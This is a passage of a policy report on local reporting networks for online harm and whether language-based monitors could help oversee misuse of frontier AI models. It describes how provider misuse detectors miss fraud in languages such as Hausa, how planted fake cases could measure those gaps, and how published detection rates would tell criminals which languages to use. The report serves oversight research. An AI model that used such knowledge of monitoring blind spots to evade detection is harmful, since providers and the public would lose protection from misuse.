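About 15% of the reports across all the portals led to removal in 2024. Most of the rest contained invalid addresses or pointed to something other than child abuse, while some concerned material the IWF had already dealt with. The same analysts assess reports from every country, so slow or unskilled reviewers cannot explain the differences in the table. The evaluators found that few people knew about the portals, that the pages were wordy and technical, and that local partners had little money to promote them. The form also requires a web address, and a parent who finds an image in a messaging app may not have one.

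Even so, analysts acted on 1,244 reports in 2024, and about three-quarters of the children in that material were aged ten or under. Much of it might have stayed online without the portals. The evaluators recommended simpler forms, reporting through services such as WhatsApp, and more money for local promotion.

### National emergency response teams

A national computer emergency response team is the official contact for cyberattacks in its country. If a security company in Germany discovers that criminals control a Zambian hospital's server, it may not know whom to call at the hospital. But it can send the technical details to Zambia's national team, which can warn the hospital and help it respond.

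Teams meet and exchange information through FIRST, an association with more than 820 members in over 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). Its members also include companies and universities. Applicants tell FIRST which members they already work with. Most of its money has come from membership and conference fees. Smaller regional networks link teams in Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe. In 2020 the non-profit Shadowserver was sending free daily reports about problems on local networks to 107 national teams covering 136 countries (Shadowserver, 2020).

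A national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) usually has no duty to answer a request for help from abroad. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025) drew on interviews and surveys with staff from 12 national teams, as well as international networks. It found that a team might answer such a request only once an attack had begun to spread to its own country. Language barriers slow replies, and when an experienced employee leaves, the team may lose that person's contacts abroad.

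Africa's network of national teams has grown but still covers a smaller share of countries than Europe's. In August 2025, 32 of Africa's 54 countries (59%) had a national team, compared with 96% of countries in Europe. Around 2020, the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, had counted only 19 in Africa, though the two counts may define a team differently. ITU has helped to set up several of the African teams, including those in Ghana, Uganda and Zambia, according to its *National CIRT*.

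Teams do not always hear about attacks. Only 30% of the African countries surveyed by INTERPOL (2025) had an incident reporting system, and 19% had a cyber threat database. In a later survey of 36 countries, 89% of respondents described underreporting as a pervasive problem, citing fear of reputational damage, a lack of forensic skills and uncertainty about the law. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) lists only five African countries that require organisations to disclose incidents within a fixed time: 24 hours in Ghana, and 72 in Kenya, Mauritius, Nigeria and South Africa.

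When victims don't report attacks, counts depend on security companies' own data. One company recorded 92% of its African ransomware detections in South Africa. South Africa has a large digital economy, but the company may also have far more customers there than elsewhere in Africa, which would inflate the country's share.

### When does a local report lead to action?

| Network | Who has to respond | Time limit | Recorded result |
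|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Partners | Meta, voluntarily | None that binds it; Meta expects 1 to 5 days | 81% of cases resolved within five days in mid-2024; no figures for action taken |
| Trusted flaggers | Platforms, under EU law | Priority, but no fixed number of days | More notices; little evidence yet on removals |
| INHOPE hotlines | Police and hosting companies, under national laws | Depends on the country | Removal in 1.4 days on average by one measure, usually over a week by another |
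| IWF portals | British analysts, then hosting companies | Depends on the hosting country | About 15% of reports led to removal in 2024 |
| Response teams | Often nobody, if the request comes from abroad | Usually none | No common record of warnings that prevented harm |

Nobody has tested experimentally what makes local reports effective. The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison from Ukraine, where partners used the same channel before and after the invasion but got quick answers only afterwards. Ethiopian partners knew their country just as well but still had to wait for answers. Adding local monitors would not have fixed these delays and might have made them longer.

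Action is also more likely when the recipient can check the report. An analyst in Greece and one in the Netherlands will usually agree about an abuse image, although countries define a child differently. By contrast, one Trusted Partner tried to explain to Meta that posts telling people to "kiss" someone were calls to kill that person, but said Meta was not interested. Meta's policy is to remove false claims that expert partners say could lead to violence, but it reserves the right to disagree with those partners. Companies therefore have the most difficulty verifying the reports for which they most need local knowledge.

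Someone must also have the power to stop the harm in time. In one INTERPOL operation, fraudsters based in Senegal tried to divert $7.9 million from a petroleum company, and the authorities froze the destination account. The fraudsters' email provider could not have frozen it.

A legal duty to respond probably helps, but there is little evidence. Of the monitors in the table, the EU's flaggers have the clearest right to a response, but the first results are mostly counts of what they sent. Meta's figures show that a company can also respond faster without such a law, at least when an outside body asks it to publish its performance.

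### What it costs the monitors

Trusted Partners complained about unpaid work more than monitors in the other networks, many of which have government or industry support. Meta says that since 2021 it has donated to about half of its partners in Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East. None of the partners Internews interviewed had received one of these donations. Some wanted payment, while others feared that taking Meta's money would make it harder to criticise the company. Aid agencies often paid for the staff time instead, so taxpayers in Europe and the United States were helping to fund safety work on Facebook.

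Partners also risk reprisals when they report armed groups or their own government. Some worried that the Meta employees who deal with that government could see who had reported it. Meta built a way to report inside its app because partners considered email unsafe. But one partner who had asked for it said Meta consulted them only after building a prototype, and they barely used the result. The IWF's portals reduce this danger by accepting anonymous reports, though an analyst then can't ask the sender to correct a wrong web address.

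Two of the 24 partners had stopped reporting because Meta answered late or not at all. Internews recommended public targets for response times, a separate route for emergencies and a dashboard showing the status of each report. It also found that if someone wrote from an address Meta had not approved, the report was lost and the sender received no warning.

Governments can also use these networks for their own purposes. The EU's independence requirement for trusted flaggers covers platforms but not governments. Hungary's media authority, for example, runs the country's Internet Hotline and also gave it trusted flagger status. The hotline receives more reports about child sexual exploitation than about anything else, and platforms can reject any notice, so the arrangement is not evidence of abuse. But a government could use the same position to pressure its critics by sending priority notices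 about their posts. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on awarding, suspending and revoking trusted flagger status, which it planned to adopt by the end of the year.

This problem is worse for national response teams because most are part of the state. Dominioni and Hinkel found that a team's close ties to the defence sector can make others reluctant to share information with it. They advise governments to define the teams' neutral role in policy, and a group of UN experts urged states in 2021 not to politicise the teams. This advice is not binding, and a journalist who suspects the government of hacking her phone would still have good reason not to report it to the government's own team.

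## Could local monitors help oversee frontier AI?

Local monitors could tell AI providers about harm that doesn't appear in the providers' records, and explain some of what does. No network is known to do this across many languages for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Such a network could borrow from disease surveillance, but copying all of it would be a mistake.

### Is misuse enough like disease?

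Looking for either problem costs money, so the poorest places record the fewest cases. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrow from epidemiology to sort AI harms into six phases. They call the first "No Evidenced Occurrence", because a lack of recorded incidents may only reflect weak detection. They could calculate a collision rate for self-driving cars because California makes companies report collisions and records the miles driven, but such good data is unusual. Outsiders can't calculate a similar rate for fraud in Hausa, because they know neither the number of frauds nor the number of conversations.

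Harm also crosses borders in both fields. A country that traces a scam gang may mostly protect people in other countries, so it has reason to spend less on the search than would be best for the world as a whole.

Reporting can also harm the provider or country that does it. A provider that publishes many cases may look less safe than one that publishes none, and a country that reveals many scammers might lose access to some AI services. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes remedies from other industries, such as confidential reports and the limited immunity that American aviation offers people who voluntarily report safety problems. Similar protection could encourage a provider to admit that its detector had missed a fraud for months.

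The comparison with disease surveillance is limited because scammers, unlike viruses, can use published reports to evade detection. GPEI can safely publish which countries fail its tests, but if a public table showed that a provider misses most fraud in Kinyarwanda, criminals could switch to that language. Monitors therefore cannot safely publish detailed detection rates before the provider has fixed the weakness, and they cannot reuse the same test cases every year.

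Private companies also hold most of the evidence, so even well-trained local monitors can't independently confirm most AI misuse unless a contract or law requires the provider to share it. A health officer who doubts a laboratory result can send another sample to a different laboratory, but a monitor in Kigali has no second source for a suspect's ChatGPT records.

Even then, privacy limits what the provider should share. A technician can test a stool sample without knowing whose it is, but deleting the name from a long conversation may not hide who wrote it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists how to balance comprehensive user data against privacy as an unsolved question. Monitors could not search conversations as freely as polio officers search hospitals for missed cases.

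Finally, governments commit some of the misuse themselves. The International Health Regulations rely on each government to report outbreaks on its own territory. Governments sometimes hide outbreaks but rarely start them on purpose, whereas Mali's surveillance platform was a project of the state intelligence service. If every report had to pass through a government office, the network would miss such cases and might expose the people who reported them.

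### Four jobs for a local monitor

Within these limits, a monitor could do four jobs, which need very different amounts of private data.

| Job | Data needed | Misuse it could catch | Misuse it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting harm seen outside the model | Scam messages, public posts and victims' accounts | Fraud and propaganda that reach local people | Plans that have not yet hurt anyone, such as weapons work |
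| Advising on flagged cases | Short excerpts with names removed, under a confidentiality agreement | Gray-zone cases that turn on slang, politics or local businesses | Anything the detector never flagged |
| Writing and running native-language tests | Access to the model, and the detector's verdict on each test | Types of request that safeguards fail to stop | Real operations, and tricks the testers did not think of |
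| Receiving warnings for victims | The targets' identities, the method of attack and advice on what to do | Further harm from operations a provider has found | Operations nobody has found, and victims nobody can identify |

Local monitors could start reporting harm that occurs outside AI platforms without access to users' conversations. Someone in Rwanda who received a "Wrong Number" message could have sent OpenAI the text, the phone number and the payment instructions. These would not have shown that the scammers used ChatGPT, but OpenAI could have searched its records for the same words. A monitor can't tell which company's model wrote a message, so each report should go to all the large providers.

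An adviser on flagged cases would answer narrow questions, such as whether a phrase is a threat or whether an organisation is what it claims to be. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments about Ghana's presidential election. Someone who followed Ghanaian politics might have known whether the organisation was an ordinary campaign group or a front for someone else.

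Five advisers who each read 20 excerpts a day, 220 days a year, would read 22,000 a year. The weak detector in the earlier example produced 5,060 alerts per million conversations, so the advisers could read every alert from about four million conversations. They would also see private material from thousands of innocent people, so the provider should filter the alerts first and consult advisers only where local knowledge might change its decision. An adviser in a small country may also know the suspect, which is a reason to ask two advisers separately before banning or reporting anyone.

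Testing is easier in languages that already have some digital resources. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) assessed 58 African languages for use in AI safety tests and rated 15 fully ready, 10 mostly ready and 33 emerging. It places the many other African languages in a lower category, for languages that need basic support first. To test misuse detectors as well as model refusals, monitors would need the provider to reveal which prompts were flagged.

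The last job can be done without access to the attacker's conversations. When Russian hackers stole more than 300,000 identity records in North Africa, a trusted contact there could have used a short warning to tell people what had been stolen and how criminals might use it. For other dangers, it might be hard to find someone to warn. NTI's *Risky Business*, written before the 2025 AI summit in Paris, found that only 27% of 141 countries in the Global South had a national AI strategy and that none of those strategies dealt with biological weapons. A health ministry could still act on a warning about a pathogen, but it might have no one expecting such a warning from an AI company.

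### Planting test cases

Polio officers can judge how well a district detects cases by comparing the number of paralysed children it reports with the number expected, but nobody knows how many Hausa speakers to expect to use AI for fraud. A network of local monitors could instead test a provider's detection by planting a known number of fake cases and counting how many the provider finds.

An independent team might write 50 fictional frauds in Hausa and 50 similar ones in English, then act them out on the live service with invented victims. A few senior people at the provider would approve the accounts, so that nobody called the police, but the staff who handle alerts would not know which cases were fake. The results might look like this:

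| Stage | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Cases planted | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged by the detector | 45 | 30 |
| Read by a person | 42 | 12 |
| Correctly judged to be fraud | 40 | 10 |

In this invented example, the provider finds 80% of the English frauds and 20% of the Hausa ones. The detector misses 20 of the 50 Hausa cases (40%), and people leave 18 of the 30 it flags unread (60%). Because the second loss is proportionally larger, the provider should probably cut false alarms or find more Hausa readers before paying for a better detector.

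Fifty cases per language are enough to show a difference this large, since the 95% confidence intervals run from about 67% to 89% for English and 11% to 33% for Hausa. That sample would be too small to distinguish a language with an 80% success rate from one with 70%.

The result would also help correct the published counts. If the provider found 12 real frauds in Hausa during the same year, dividing by 20% suggests that about 60 took place. Allowing only for the uncertainty in the test, the number could be from 36 to 107. This range is wide, but it is a much better estimate than 12.

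This correction works only if the planted frauds are about as hard to find as real ones. In polio surveillance, the resemblance occurs naturally because other kinds of limp paralysis look like polio. A planted fraud looks real only if its author knows how local gangs work this year, which is a strong reason to have local people write the cases and to replace the cases often. Some cases would also have to involve several linked accounts, because a single conversation would not test whether the provider could spot something like the dating studio. Planting is less suitable for weapons work, where a realistic test that succeeded could produce dangerous instructions.

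The same idea could test the people around the detector. Polio laboratories must identify the contents of test samples to keep their accreditation. A network could send comparable test reports from Ethiopia and Ukraine and time the answers, or send each national contact a practice warning and see who replies. Providers could publish the results by region after repairing the worst gaps. No AI provider is known to publish such results by language.

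### What INTAiC would do

The closest thing to an international network against AI misuse is the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC), which the Paris Peace Forum (2026) launched on 8 July 2026. Its contributors include experts from Microsoft, the French security firm Orange Cyberdefense, the Cyber Threat Alliance and Protect.ngo, which helps charities defend themselves. The organisations named at the launch were mostly European and American.

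INTAiC's main product is an annual AI-Cyber Threat Index. Partners keep control of their data and contribute analysis, which INTAiC combines to estimate how much AI helps attackers and whom the attacks harm. The planned evidence includes prices on criminal markets and the effects of attacks on hospitals, charities and local governments. The Paris Peace Forum promised the first edition for its meeting on 10 and 11 November 2026, but it is unclear whether the index came out then.

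Letting partners keep their data makes it easier for competitors to take part and protects users' privacy. But outsiders then cannot check a provider's analysis against its records, so the index could miss the same kinds of misuse that the threat reports miss. For example, if no partner has noticed fraud in Kinyarwanda, combining their analyses will not reveal it.

A yearly index also comes too late to help a victim. CyberScoop's *French nonprofit starts global intelligence and research hub for AI cyber threats* describes a quick-response coalition of governments and businesses as one of the project's top goals, but the founding white paper says INTAiC is not a real-time exchange of threat information.

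INTAiC plans to train governments and help them write strategies, with particular attention to "digital middle powers". That could help countries with a cybersecurity agency that needs new skills, but may do less for those without one. It has also looked at who pays for independent expertise. Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber Capable AI* (2026) draws on consultations with researchers and funders in ten countries and describes a field split between separate research communities. At a UN meeting the same month, France and the Forum held a roundtable, the United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace*, on sharing the benefits of AI in cybersecurity more fairly. These efforts concern cyberattacks and research on them, so other bodies would still need to handle propaganda and much ordinary fraud.

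### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is broader. Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which left the call open to other signatories. The version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, the only African signatory, for a total of nine governments. It lists nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

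The signatories commit to sharing information and building early-warning systems. They recognise the value of timely reports about serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI and other signs of serious harm, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees and "other relevant stakeholders". A local monitor might be able to use such a channel to report a provider that was ignoring reports, if the concern counted as a systemic risk.

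The declaration does not mention languages or local monitors, provide any funding, or require providers to warn the victims of misuse. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration lacked enforcement power. It may be most useful to local monitors because two large providers have now endorsed the principle of shared warnings, and others can hold them to it.

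### Incident reporting and its gaps

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents could help monitors, but they differ widely. The EU's AI Act covers serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to health, property or the environment. A single romance fraud might not qualify, even though thousands of them together would cause serious harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* explains that some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss. That would give regulators many more reports to read.

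*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI in eight of the twenty jurisdictions: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Where a duty exists, each company or public body has to report only on what it controls. If a gang in Lima writes its messages with one company's model and makes its pictures with another's, each company might see something too minor to report. None of the twenty has created a body to combine evidence from different companies.

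Public databases of AI incidents are meant to fill the gap, and they draw mostly on news stories. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that three countries accounted for 60% of the incidents in one such database, AIAAIC. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that these databases miss unreported cases and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. They can also be slow, and Abraham and colleagues calculated that reports about self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database came an average of 170 days after the event. Local monitors could add cases that no newspaper covered, though a country with an active monitor would then look worse than its neighbours.

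### Proposals from Africa and Asia

Segun and colleagues, researchers and practitioners mostly at African institutions, propose an African AI safety institute, an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. Testing in the 25 languages rated fully or mostly ready would almost meet that target. In August 2025, when they wrote, no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, and only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

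*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), which focuses on India, suggests building on existing institutions. ITU, the UN agency that supports national response teams, could expand its mandate to cover AI incidents other than cyberattacks. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* also recommends that ITU lead work on common reporting rules that include developing countries. Using response teams would be quicker than creating new offices, but most of these teams are part of the state and would be a poor choice for handling reports about state surveillance.

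Others are more concerned with power over AI than with detecting misuse. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that people who care about Global South countries should try to influence how companies develop advanced models. A network that only reported harm after a model's release would fall well short of that. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) calls for these countries to coordinate their positions before global negotiations. It also found that only 25 countries have reports or platforms for monitoring and evaluation.

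Latin America features more in the diplomacy than in detailed plans for monitoring. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that Brazil was a partner country at the 2026 G7 summit, along with India, Kenya and South Korea, and that the summit discussed sharing incident information. None of these proposals is yet a funded, working network of local monitors.

### What would 60 language desks cost?

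Suppose a network opened a desk for each of 60 languages, with five people per desk and an average cost of $60,000 per person:

60 × 5 × $60,000 = $18 million a year

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported. Running the language desks for a year would cost about 0.03% of a full year's revenue at that rate.

Anyone can change the assumptions behind the estimate. Sixty languages would be far more than most safety tests cover, but a small share of the world's 7,000. A salary of $60,000 would buy much more in Nairobi than in Tokyo. If each person worked 40 hours a week, a team of five could barely keep one person on duty for all 168 hours.

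It also covers only staff. The desks would need offices, secure computers, lawyers, training and help for monitors who received threats. Technical assistance, mostly staff and consultants, took about 34% of the 2025 polio surveillance budget. If salaries took the same share of the network's budget, the total would be more than $50 million a year. That may be too high, because language desks would not have to transport refrigerated samples, as polio surveillance does.

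The providers would also need staff to answer the desks' reports. If each desk sent 1,000 reports a year and each report took an hour to handle, the providers would need about 35 more full-time staff. If the budget leaves them out, the desks could wait months for replies, as Meta's partners in Ethiopia did despite having a reporting channel. The estimate also leaves out police investigations, which could cost much more than the desks.

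### Who should pay?

The flu contribution is the most promising health model, because it splits a fixed bill among companies and has brought in nearly all the money due. AI providers could split the cost of the desks in proportion to their revenue. If the desks cost $18 million, companies with combined revenue of $100 billion would pay 0.018% of that revenue.

In return, flu companies get the viruses they need from the network to make vaccines. AI providers would get test results and early warnings, but a company that refused to pay would also benefit if the desks shut down a gang that used several models. The network could keep its best tests for companies that pay, but this would leave the users and victims of other companies' models less protected. A voluntary scheme may therefore work only as long as companies would be embarrassed to refuse.

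A compulsory levy would solve that problem for the companies a government has the power to charge. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets the European Commission charge the largest platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income for their supervision. A cap based on profit would exempt many AI companies, so a levy on revenue would be more dependable. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss in the quarter when it took in $17 billion. Even a revenue levy would raise little from a developer that gives its model away, although that model might create plenty of work for the desks.

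Aid donors or foundations could open desks sooner. A pooled fund like the Pandemic Fund would spread control, though it might favour groups that write good applications. A single donor could end the work as suddenly as Britain closed the Fleming Fund. Donor money might suit the first few years of training and equipment, with a levy to cover salaries. If a single provider funded the desks, monitors would worry, as some of Meta's partners do, that they could lose their income by criticising the company.

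Whoever pays, an independent board should choose the languages and commission the planted tests. Otherwise a company could spend its share on commercially useful languages such as Spanish and French and leave out Hausa. Monitors should also be paid for the reports they already send, because providers spend least when charities do the work for free.

### Would better models make local people unnecessary?

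Models already translate well between many languages, and stronger models will need less help with Khmer or Hausa. If a provider can get reliable translation and judgement from a model, paying five people to do the same would be wasteful. Some of the 60 desks might need only two people within a few years.

Contacts and recent local knowledge are harder to replace. A model may be able to name every bank in Ghana but not the fraud officer who will answer the phone tonight, and it may miss a payment scam that started last week. It could search the web, but some evidence exists only in victims' private messages, which they may be more willing to show to a local charity than to an American company. Better detection also would not necessarily lead to better decisions. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, where the conversations were in English and the user was in a country the company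 knew well, but it did not call the police.

Planted test cases could settle much of this argument. A provider could handle half of them with a model alone and half with a model and a local adviser. If the advisers made no difference in Swahili over several rounds, the network could spend the money for their salaries on advisers in a language where they did.

### Can monitors see open-weight misuse?

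Local monitors can help even when a scammer runs an open-weight model on their own computer, where neither the provider nor the monitors can observe it. The scam messages still reach victims' phones. A monitor who collects one can warn other people, the phone company and the bank, none of whom needs to know which model the scammer used.

Reports of harm outside the monitored services could also show whether criminals are leaving those services. Suppose providers can match 40 of every 100 scam reports in Swahili to accounts in their records, but only 15 a year later. Either the scammers have moved to models the providers cannot see, or the providers have become worse at finding them. The first explanation is more likely if the providers still find the same share of planted test cases.

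Local monitoring would not help with misuse that leaves no public trace. Monitors might never notice a laboratory using its own model to work on a toxin, or a finished surveillance platform like Mali's. Stopping such projects depends on other controls, such as checks on synthetic DNA orders or reporting by journalists with sources inside the state.

### Would governments capture the network?

Some governments would try to use local monitors for their own ends. Segun and colleagues point to Nigeria, which reportedly asked in 2022 for access to Twitter's systems so that it could delete posts it considered inappropriate or hostile to the government. A government that controlled a language desk could report its critics as scammers, learn who had complained about the police, or block investigations of its own propaganda.

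The network's design can limit the damage a captured desk could do. Advisers would see excerpts without names, and the provider would make the final decision, so a captured desk could mislead a provider but could not look up a user. At least two unconnected organisations should be able to report in each language, so that a provider can compare their reports. Planted cases would also help detect capture. If a desk correctly identifies ordinary fraud but keeps clearing fictional campaigns that favour the ruling party, someone should investigate it.

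Organising desks by language instead of country also gives the network more choice about where to base them and who can help. A Swahili desk in Kenya could take reports from Tanzania, and exiles could help with a language whose speakers mostly live under one repressive government. Exiles would be safer but further from events, and they may have political aims of their own. In some countries the network might have nobody it could safely ask to receive a warning, and victims there would remain less protected.

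The governments of providers' home countries could also capture the network. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to report malicious activity to the US government, so it might pass on a tip from a Kenyan group. The group should know that before deciding whether to take part.
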